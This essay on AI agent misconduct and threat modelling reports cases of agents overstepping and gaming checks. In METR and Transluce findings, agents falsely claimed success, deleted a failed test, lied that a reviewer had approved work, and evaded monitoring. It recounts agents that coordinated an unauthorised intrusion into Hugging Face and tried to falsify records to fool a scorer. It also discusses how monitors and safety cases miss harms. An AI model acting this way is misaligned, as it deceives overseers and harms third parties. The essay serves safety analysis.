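METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

An agent with no lasting goal may still want a secret deployment. In the 80,000 Hours video *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin explains that agents usually work within a limit on computing power, and that an agent that gets hold of more is more likely to finish its task. In one case, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had been given, but the account had run out of credit. The agent acknowledged that its instructions called for GPT-3.5, noted that the scorer checked only the output,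 and went online to find a free model to use instead.

Cheating of this kind becomes very common when tasks are hard enough. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor.

80,000 Hours also describes rogue deployments as serving the models' "own independent goals", which goes further than this evidence supports. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a task has a motive to start a rogue deployment, but no reason to keep it running once the task is done.

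METR found that agents were weak at stealth and strategic judgement. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling good plans for evading oversight from bad ones. In a separate trial, Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible, and earned nothing in any of four runs. If such agents had often tried to gain lasting power, they would probably have left traces, so the lack of known cases is some evidence that they didn't often try. A patient schemer might have held back because it knew its own limits, but that also takes strategic judgement.

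METR relied partly on what the companies chose to share. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the release of its information, and all could redact non-public details. METR says that any redactions it did not mention were not important to its conclusions.

### The catalogue and its gaps

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It contained 44 cases in June 2026. METR scores each case on two four-tier scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The lowest tier covers conduct within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers conduct that could withstand an active investigation or an effort to shut the agent down.

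Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

METR found 18 of the incidents in its own tests of what models can do, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cheating solutions. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may publish more than OpenAI, so we can't conclude that its agents misbehave seven times as often. METR also chose many of the cases for being interesting, so we can't conclude that 57% of all misconduct involves both overreach and deception. A Claude Opus 4.7 model graded severity within each tier, although seven of the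 incidents involved Opus 4.7.

The collection also gives a skewed picture of what kind of actor a misaligned AI is. METR includes only deliberate acts, which excludes much of what an erratic agent would do. An agent that wiped a database out of confusion, as the Replit and PocketOS agents may have done, would not qualify. A strategic adversary that hid successfully would also be missing, because nobody would have reported it. Overeager agents are the most likely to remain, since they break rules knowingly and often get caught. METR excludes tests designed to provoke misalignment, which makes the cases more realistic but doesn't correct either gap.

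A count of ordinary sessions avoids some of these problems, because nobody selected the sessions for being dramatic. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These acts, too, made assigned work look finished.

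### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of them had worked together for days, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Of the real incidents, this one is the hardest to describe as the work of simply strategic or simply erratic agents.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. It proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data it should be able to reach only through the attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. Each agent had permission to attack one practice target, but not anybody else.

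OpenAI and METR each reconstructed what happened. OpenAI published a technical report. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

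ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the flaw in the program can't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of this difference may arise because agents with harder tasks tend to work for longer, and OpenAI found that longer-running agents were more likely to join the discussion. Even so, it is what we would expect of agents that overstep when they can't finish a task properly.

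The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they thought the scorer would notice this in the record. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to METR, agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had, so their later efforts to deceive the scorer were unnecessary.

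### How the agents organised themselves

About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to take part in the attack. The main events were these:

- On 8 July, an agent decided that its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
- On 9 July, this agent handed its work to a successor, which set up several large projects to deceive the scorer.
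- On 10 July, another agent obtained access to Hugging Face accounts and told the others.
- On 11 July, hundreds of agents left what they were doing and joined the attack.
- Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including the main organisers of the attack. The investigators don't know why.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face shut out those that remained.

The handover is the clearest example of a plan lasting longer than the agent that made it. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. It introduced itself and asked for notes. The first agent reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects.

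The successor soon decided to delegate, and while it was active it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the successor. In some projects, agents tried to make impossible tasks solvable. In others, they tried to alter the record of an agent's work or interfere with the scoring. By 13 July, no project had produced a general way to fool the scorer.

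The agents also developed rules for working together. Some files had an owner, and any agent could veto a plan or ask the others to wait. In one case, an important shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up what others had done before, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

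In other cases the rules worked badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one posted under another's name by mistake. Several announced patterns in their crashes, but the next crashes did not fit them. Their campaign lasted for days and had a clear direction, but much of the work was careless.

### Why they joined

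The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
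| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that most agents mainly wanted clues about the scorer, while OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions. On both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score. METR's account seems better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. However, the investigators had little time to check the labels, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

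The agents knew they had no permission. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its test. OpenAI's explanation for much of GPT-5.6's earlier overreach, that the model reads its permissions too generously, therefore doesn't fit well here.

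Although the attack was large, the agents' deception was mostly aimed at automated systems rather than people. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their work, and about 7% managed it in small trials. Their stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people, although a few gave Hugging Face misleading descriptions of what they were submitting.

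The agents also made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, even from the scorer they feared, and seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. This makes their stated motives more credible than if they had been writing for an audience. Still, an agent can have a motive it never states.

### Sacrifice and refusal

Some agents hurt their own chances of success in order to help the others. The group wanted to run experiments that would probably make the agent running them fail its task, so some agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little computing budget left. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the results could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent said its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it appears to have decided to go ahead with the experiment out of fairness.

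An agent that cares only about its own score might take such a risk if it thinks it has already lost. Another volunteer, which still had a very large budget, reasoned that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew from an ambitious version of it because the danger to its own task seemed to outweigh the benefit.

These agents had little to lose from the experiments because their prospects were already low, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to help. Several wrote that the results would help their "peers" but not themselves, and one called its contribution altruistic. The investigators noticed no agents that took from the group without contributing.

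A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another continued the attack but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it thought this was a serious ethical risk. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for permission. The agent that vetoed the email, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, had obtained access to the Hugging Face accounts the day before the main attack.

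That veto is hard to reconcile with a single consistent goal. An agent that would do anything for a passing score should have allowed the email. Respect for other people's property doesn't explain the agent's behavior either, because it broke into the accounts. It seems to have had several rules of unequal strength, and under pressure it gave up its rule against breaking in but kept its rule against manipulating a person.

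None of the agents told a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no user to tell. Others raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

### What the investigators did not examine

OpenAI and the outside team agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The team did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training. Its investigation also excluded OpenAI's later plans and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

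The first of these omissions matters most for anyone modelling the threat. The agents had stolen access to another company's systems to pass a test, but we can't tell from the transcripts what they would have done for a larger gain. To find out, researchers would have to put the same model in new situations. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and closed it to research, so the team couldn't question it.

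The team also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though agents running on it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing, and its summary of one plainly deceptive act was misleadingly mild. The team could not rule out that it had misled them, so there may have been more deception than they report.

OpenAI did look at training, and found that cheating had increased over the runs behind the main model. In one case, the model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to explore systems outside the task also increased during one of these runs. These findings support the training step in the account of overeagerness, for which the earlier evidence was mostly indirect. However, they come from OpenAI's own review, and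 no outside team has checked them.

The habit of cooperating may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents learned to use improvised channels when they didn't have the tool, and training reinforced this. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking others to upload it, and other agents soon found such notes and wrote their own. Training could plausibly explain much of the apparent altruism, since agents rewarded for helping teammates may treat any agent they meet as a teammate.

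OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The combination may have been rare, but this is less reassuring because, according to its own chronology, OpenAI had already seen most of the parts. Agents had improvised message boards in May, and in late June they took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure during an earlier run of the same test.

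### How well each assumption fits

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gave METR's evidence about the intrusion at a hearing titled "Rogue AI". Much of the agents' behaviour resembled that of a strategic adversary, and wanting to pass a test was enough to produce it. The agents pursued one aim for days, divided the work, knew they were breaking the rules and practised deceiving their scorer. They also gathered access and tools with no immediate use, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of agents with almost any goal.

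The investigators found no goal beyond the test. The successor had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also run the practice targets, and it seemed to lose interest once its helpers found no sign of this, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An adversary preparing for a later opportunity would have had good reason to be quieter and to avoid attacking a well-known company over a test score.

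Assuming the agents were erratic explains the false alarms, the accidental impersonation and the uneven ethics, but it can't explain why over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined it. If each had acted on a passing impulse, they would have done different things. They acted alike because they faced the same obstacle and shared a false belief.

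Overeagerness best explains the agents' motive, since the trouble began with blocked tasks that the agents wanted to count as done. It explains the scale of what they did less well. An overeager agent should stop when its task ends and care little about anyone else's, but these agents passed on unfinished work and ran experiments that could help only others.

Whether agents attacked also depended heavily on context. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 700 attackers made up at most 3.5% of them. Among agents that had spent time on the message board, more than 90% attacked. In OpenAI's later experiments, the tendency to attack outside systems during this test fell by a factor of more than 100 when models ran with the instructions and software that customers use.

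None of the four assumptions, as people usually state them, covers a goal that belongs to a group. Each agent had one narrow task and would stop running within days. Together they pursued a broader goal, finding a general way to pass impossible tasks, and the effort continued after individual agents had gone. The message board served as their shared memory. Suppose a different server agent works each night, reads the previous night's note about getting round a disk limit, makes a little progress and updates the note. After a month, this would look to the company like the work of one patient planner, although no agent had planned beyond the morning.

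This persistence can pass between models. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. Redwood Research's concern about misalignment spreading after release therefore applies to methods and unfinished projects as well as goals.

The agents' mistake about the scorer suggests a way to test whether they had goals beyond passing. Researchers could recreate the message board in a sealed environment and, partway through, truthfully tell the agents that nobody will check how they obtained their flags. Agents that want only a passing score should submit the flags and stop. If some stayed to gather more access, or kept the group going after they had passed every task, that would be much better evidence of a lasting goal than anything in the July transcripts.

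## Does planning for a strategic adversary also cover erratic agents?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face resembled schemers in some ways and careless employees in others. A company that has to protect a server next week can't wait for researchers to settle which description is right, but it could plan for a strategic adversary and trust the same safeguards to stop anything milder.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity, Google DeepMind argues that where developers have to defend against adversaries, the defences must withstand deliberate attack and so "should be sufficient to prevent harm from mistakes". A mistake here is a harm that the AI didn't know it would cause. Google DeepMind sees two likely exceptions: an AI doing research that invents something dangerous without realising it, and military uses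 in which competition pushes people to deploy AI despite the risks. It leaves mistakes out of the rest of the plan.

### The argument as a maximum

Let B be the set of all courses of action open to an agent, given its abilities and access. Let H(b) be the harm that a course b would do with the safeguards in place, and let L be the most harm the owner can accept. Then:

if max H(b) ≤ L over all b in B, then H(b) ≤ L for every b in B

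Suppose the server agent has three options on a given night. It can leave the audit log alone (no harm), compress it badly and lose some entries (2 units of harm), or delete it along with its backup (8 units). If the owner can accept up to 10 units, every option is within the limit, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. An erratic agent that takes these options 90%, 8% and 2% of the time does 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 8 = 0.32 units of harm on average. That average can't exceed 8 units, the harm from the worst option, so the erratic agent stays within the limit too.

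The argument holds only if the erratic agent has the same abilities and access as the agent the developer planned for. Harm must be defined the same way for both and measured over the same period and number of tasks. The developer must also have identified the most harm such an agent could cause, which may be worse than anything the developer has imagined.

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a strategic adversary does what best serves its goals, which isn't necessarily the most harmful thing it can do. A schemer that wants to keep running wouldn't wipe the machine it runs on, and it would avoid any damage obvious enough to get it replaced. An erratic agent has no such reason to hold back. If the schemer's best plan would do 8 units of harm and wiping the server would do 50, a developer who considered only the schemer's plan might prepare for only the 8. To get an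 upper bound on the harm, the developer has to plan for the worst command the agent could issue, whether or not a sensible schemer would issue it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found a similar gap in a published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They adapted a Google DeepMind safety case to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. According to the original, a model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming unless it had both strong stealth abilities and basic situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues objected that some harm needs no stealth, and that a misaligned AI could do damage without understanding its situation. A clumsy saboteur, for example, could cause harm in this way. The gap matters even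 more if an argument about scheming is meant to cover accidents too.

### What testers and threat models leave out

Developers often look for the worst case by having people or other models attack the safeguards. If the most damaging attack they find does 6 units of harm, the true maximum is at least that and could be much higher. Testers who imitate a clever saboteur also tend to try clever attacks, so they may never test a simple mistake, such as a cleanup script that runs on the whole disk because the folder's name is mistyped.

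Hubinger's proposed war game would search more widely, because the model wins if any strategy it can devise succeeds. But the game could miss a model that has no plan to uncover. In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, Hubinger concedes that a model could fail the game and still shift public opinion just by talking persuasively to people about how good AI is.

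*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer and cause harm even though nobody has attacked them or asked for anything harmful. However, the study counts a case only if the agent takes coordinated, goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome. It excludes general mistakes, in which the agent understands the user correctly but makes an error in carrying out the task. For example, an agent that meant to delete a temporary file but picked the wrong one would not count.

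Few researchers study both kinds of failure. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating agents, covers 61 papers on safety. Of these, 29 deal with attacks and manipulation, 23 with topics such as failing safely and stopping in time, and only nine with both. In such a divided field, researchers could easily fail to notice that a defence works against attackers but not against accidents.

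Threat models can leave out accidents in the same way. Anthropic's threat model excludes honest mistakes, and most of the pathways it examines are deliberate projects, such as planting backdoors in code. Mowshowitz objects that this focus on intended harm misses much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July, which he considers mostly incidental. He also cites an example from AI safety researcher Nate Soares of an AI that is careless about how it starts other agents, some of which turn out misaligned. Under Anthropic's definition, the carelessness is a failure of skill rather than misalignment, even though it leads to misalignment.

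### Harms and safeguards that don't carry over

Safeguards that limit catastrophic harm can still allow smaller harms to add up to a large total. Google DeepMind doesn't count harms that happen regularly as severe, which excludes self-driving car crashes because human drivers crash all the time. In April, Anthropic prioritized pathways that could greatly raise the likelihood of a later disaster, for example by increasing the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. These limits are sensible for a study of catastrophes. But if safeguards guaranteed only that no single act did more than 100 units of harm, an agent could do 99 units every day, or 36,135 units in a year, without breaking the limit.

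The formula also assumes that harm depends only on what the agent does, whereas some safeguards respond to its reasoning. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for deceit might stop a saboteur from deleting a log but let a confused agent issue the same command. Google DeepMind acknowledges this limitation in informed oversight, its main approach to misalignment, in which overseers try to learn everything the AI knows about its own output. They can discover a dangerous side effect that the AI is hiding, but they can't learn from the AI how destructive a new compound is if it designed the compound without realising this itself.

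Safeguards against stealth can also be too slow to stop an erratic agent. A reviewer who reads the server's logs every evening has a good chance of catching a schemer that prepares for three weeks, but could not have stopped the agent that erased PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

Besides getting past a defence built for a strategic adversary, erratic agents could weaken it by producing more worrying sessions than researchers can read. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's automatic filters pass the most worrying sessions to researchers, who read around 50 a week. If a faulty update made agents so clumsy that the filters passed on 5,000 equally worrying sessions in a week, the researchers could read only 1% of them, and a schemer's session among them would probably go unread.

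Access tends to change after someone has calculated the bound. An owner who fears a schemer may keep the agent away from the live database, then grant it access after a year without incident convinces them that it isn't scheming. The original bound doesn't apply to the new arrangement. Barrett and colleagues address this by limiting their claim about code review to one version of the model with specified supporting software and permissions. If any of these change, the agent may only propose code until the company has tested it again.

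A bound on what one agent can do also doesn't bound what a group can do. If one agent knows a server's password and another can reach the server, together they can delete everything on it, though neither could do much alone. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion apart, so a threat model that covered each agent separately would have left out the most important thing they did, which was to work together.

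### When the adversary is only a possibility

So far the developer has assumed that the adversary exists. Risk assessments often multiply the harm it would cause by the probability that it exists, which changes what the resulting estimate can cover.

Take some invented numbers. There is a 1% chance that a model is a strategic adversary, and if it is, it will do 1,000 units of harm despite the safeguards. The model also carries out ten million tasks. In one task out of 100,000, it does something erratic that would cause one unit of harm, and safeguards prevent half of these harms. The expected harms are:

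adversary: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

erratic acts: 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 50

An assessor who assumes the adversary is present reports 1,000 units, which is more than the 50 from erratic acts. If the assessor instead multiplies the 1,000 by the probability that an adversary is present, the result is 10, which is too low to be a conservative bound on the erratic acts. It would reach 50 only if that probability were at least 5%.

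The difference affects what a company should buy. Suppose it can afford a measure that halves the adversary's harm or one that halves the erratic harm, but not both. If it compares 1,000 with 50, the first measure seems to prevent 500 units of harm and the second only 25. After discounting, the figures are 5 and 25. The company might still reasonably choose the first measure, because it might survive many small losses but not one enormous loss, and expected harm doesn't reflect that difference.

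The earlier argument from stakes reached the opposite result because it assumed that developers prevent 99% of the erratic agent's harm. Under that assumption, the erratic acts here would cause only 1 unit of harm, and the adversary would again be the larger risk. So the comparison depends heavily on how well developers fix the failures they see and on how likely a schemer is.

Published assessments often discount the risk of harm by how likely the model is to attempt it. In April, Anthropic estimated overall risk by considering how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt was to succeed. This is sensible for estimating the risk from attempts, but an estimate that is low mainly because the model is unlikely to try gives no assurance about harm the model would cause without trying.

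Barrett and colleagues avoid the problem by giving scheming and mistakes separate limits. Their imaginary company wants the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to stay below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. They allot half of this risk to human malice and divide the rest equally between scheming and mistakes, allowing each up to 1 in 40,000. They leave the argument about mistakes to a separate safety case, which they didn't write, and they acknowledge that they didn't derive the overall target. Still, giving mistakes their own limit makes it clear that this safety case is missing, which a single limit on scheming would have hidden.

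The choice of assumption can also change which safeguards seem worthwhile. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes situations in which something is working against you from those in which bad outcomes are simply common. A misaligned AI will look for any gap its developers have left, so closing only some of the gaps achieves little. Nothing in the training process is working to produce a dangerous model, so the risk there depends on how many of the models it might produce are dangerous.

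A partial safeguard can reduce the damage an erratic agent does even if it wouldn't stop an adversary. Suppose a server accepts ten equally destructive commands, and its owner blocks nine of them. An adversary uses the tenth and does as much damage as before. But suppose an erratic agent used to issue each of the ten equally often by accident. If it doesn't look for a substitute when a command is blocked, it now does 90% less damage. A developer who judged the block only by its effect on an adversary would reject it as useless.

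### Why engineers design for the worst case anyway

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although most messages interest nobody. Shlegeris explains that this unrealistic assumption is useful because any method that works under it also works when fewer people are listening. If cryptographers can't find such a method, they learn that they have to keep eavesdroppers out some other way. The assumption is also simple, so they don't have to estimate who is listening and how often.

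The strategic-adversary assumption similarly helps AI developers, who are often wrong or unsure about a model's motives, because a safeguard that would work against a malicious model doesn't depend on judging the model's intentions correctly. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman doubted that developers could rule out rare failures in which something in the context causes a model to depart from its normal character.

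This reasoning is most convincing for safeguards that restrict what an agent can do, whatever it is thinking. Barrett and colleagues propose physical limits on the company's robots that no software can override. If a robot's arm can't move fast enough to injure anyone, it doesn't matter whether a faulty line of code was deliberate or a mistake. Google DeepMind also recommends "shields", which check that an AI's action is safe before carrying it out. An AI system that cooled data centres used one to stay within safe operating conditions. These safeguards come closest to meeting the conditions of the maximum argument because they reduce the harm from every course of action, so nobody has to predict which one the agent will take. However, they protect only against the dangers their designers thought to limit.

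Planning for an adversary also doesn't require assuming it is all-powerful. Researchers who study control protocols (procedures for using a possibly misaligned model safely) generally measure how good models are at causing harm, as Redwood Research explains in *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*.

### What worst-case planning costs

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, argues that people who imagine the worst outcome and act as if it were certain do only half of a cost-benefit analysis. They neglect probability, and they can use the same reasoning to support either side of a decision. For example, a nuclear power plant might melt down, but without the plant a country might run out of electricity and collapse into anarchy. Similarly, a company could keep an agent off its servers because the agent might delete the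 audit log, or insist on using one because an overworked engineer might delete it.

Precautions against attackers can also cause new accidents. An essay quoted on Schneier's blog describes how slower and more expensive airport security in the United States led some people to drive short distances instead of flying. Driving is far more dangerous, and one study estimated that the extra driving caused at least 500 road deaths a year. Similarly, if a company makes its approved AI agent too slow and restricted to be useful, staff may start running an unapproved one from their own accounts, where none of the safeguards apply.

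This criticism applies mainly to expensive safeguards. Keeping a second copy of the audit log where the agent can't delete it costs little and helps against both strategic and erratic agents.

Nuclear power provides a well-documented example of worst-case design missing an accident. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe damage after minor equipment failures that its operators misunderstood. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that regulators and the industry had naturally asked what the worst possible equipment failure was. They had thoroughly studied the sudden break of a huge cooling-water pipe, and believed that if they could control that, they didn't need to analyse lesser accidents.

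The lesser accident needed a different response. A large break develops so fast that machines must react automatically, but a small one may develop slowly and require people to make the right decisions. At Three Mile Island, the operators were confused and turned off the emergency cooling. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the cooling on. It also suggested that the control room's designers may have concentrated on large breaks, which leave operators little time to act, and so neglected what operators need in a slow accident.

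Even the physical effects differed from those planned for. When licensing the plant, the utility and the regulator had agreed that a large break wouldn't produce a significant concentration of hydrogen for weeks. The Commission found that in the first ten hours of the real accident, the damaged reactor produced enough hydrogen to cause a burn or explosion inside the containment building.

The operators made things much worse, yet this planning had left them out of the analysis. Roger Mattson, a senior official at the regulator, told the Commission that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good". They therefore believed that leaving operators out was cautious, because the real plant would have extra help. A developer could make the same mistake by leaving human reviewers out of an AI threat model in the belief that they can only improve safety. A reviewer who misread an agent's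 harmless slip as sabotage might shut it down halfway through a database repair and lose the data.

Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, added that people had already analysed and predicted this type of accident, but that the industry had given it too little attention. The Commission's findings support him. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier described an earlier incident in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same error could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

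## Estimating how often agents take rare harmful actions

A company that plans for a strategic adversary can start from the worst thing the agent could do, but one that plans for erratic agents also has to know how often they go wrong. Suppose a company runs 5,000 server agents every night. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per night of deleting the only copy of an audit log, the company loses about five logs a night and can't use the agents. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it loses one log about every five and a half years.

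A threat model that treats an agent as erratic therefore needs a rate to predict much. Given a rate, the company can predict roughly how many deletions to expect in a given number of similar nights, whether or not anyone is watching, and check that prediction. But the most serious acts are often so rare that testers never see one.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose testers run the server agent 10,000 times and it never deletes the log. If the agent has a chance p of deleting it in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record over n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record, we can set this chance to 5%:

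(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no deletions, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows up to 30,000 deletions in 100 million real runs.

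The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n will almost always contain none. Testers then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

To show that 100 million real runs will produce fewer than one deletion on average, testers would need 300 million test runs without a deletion. In general, they would need three times as many test runs as the agent will ever have in real use. If one deletion occurs in n test runs, the upper bound on the deletion rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With three deletions, it rises to about 7.8/n.

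The rule also assumes that testers notice every harmful act. If they notice only 60%, the upper bound for a clean record rises to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to count cheating in its evaluations, and treats the results as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss cases. NIST had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, but also warns that its tool may have missed some.

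A small check of the monitor can't remove this doubt, even if it finds no misses. Qu and colleagues had 50 of their runs labelled again, and the second labelling found no overeager run that their scoring rules had missed. Even if all 50 runs were overeager, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to about 6%, and with fewer overeager runs that limit would be higher.

### When runs resemble one another

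Testers usually write a limited number of situations and vary the details. Qu and colleagues, for example, produced their 500 scenarios by varying examples of 24 basic types. Each variation adds less information than a new situation would, as in the search for rare triggers.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula for the number of independent runs that a clustered sample is worth:

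effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each cluster of similar runs, and the correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes of two runs from the same cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the outcomes of runs from different clusters, and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose the 10,000 runs cover 100 situations with 100 runs each, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is then 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the sample gives as much information as about 917 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.33%.

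| Correlation within a situation | Effective runs | Upper bound on the rate | Deletions allowed in 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% | 327,000 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% | 1.5 million |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 3 million |

The formula is an approximation, but a simple case gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the agent deletes the log in 10% of runs in dangerous situations and never in any other, which makes the correlation about 0.1. If one of the 100 test situations were dangerous, testers would almost certainly see a deletion in its 100 runs. So if they see no deletions, almost certainly none of the 100 was dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 3% of all situations could still be dangerous, so the agent could delete the log in up to 0.3% of runs (10% of 3%). Running the same situations another 100 times each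 would hardly lower this figure.

Testers can't estimate the correlation from a record with no harmful acts. They could estimate it from milder, more common acts, such as editing files the agent should have left alone, but serious acts may cluster differently. An assessor who wants a conservative bound can assume a correlation of 1 and count situations instead of runs.

### Making the rare event common

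If testers would have to wait too long for a rare event, they can choose inputs that make it more likely and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a new mix of inputs in which the harmful act should be common.
2. Run the model on this mix and record each harmful act.
3. Multiply each harmful act by a weight, which is the probability of its input in normal use divided by the probability of that input in the new mix.
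4. Add up the weighted acts and divide by the number of runs.

Suppose the disk's index is corrupted on one night in a million, and the server agent deletes the log on half of those nights and never otherwise. Testers run the agent 1,000 times, corrupt the index in 100 of those runs, and see 50 deletions. Each deletion has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in two million. With ordinary sampling, they would need two million runs to see one deletion on average.

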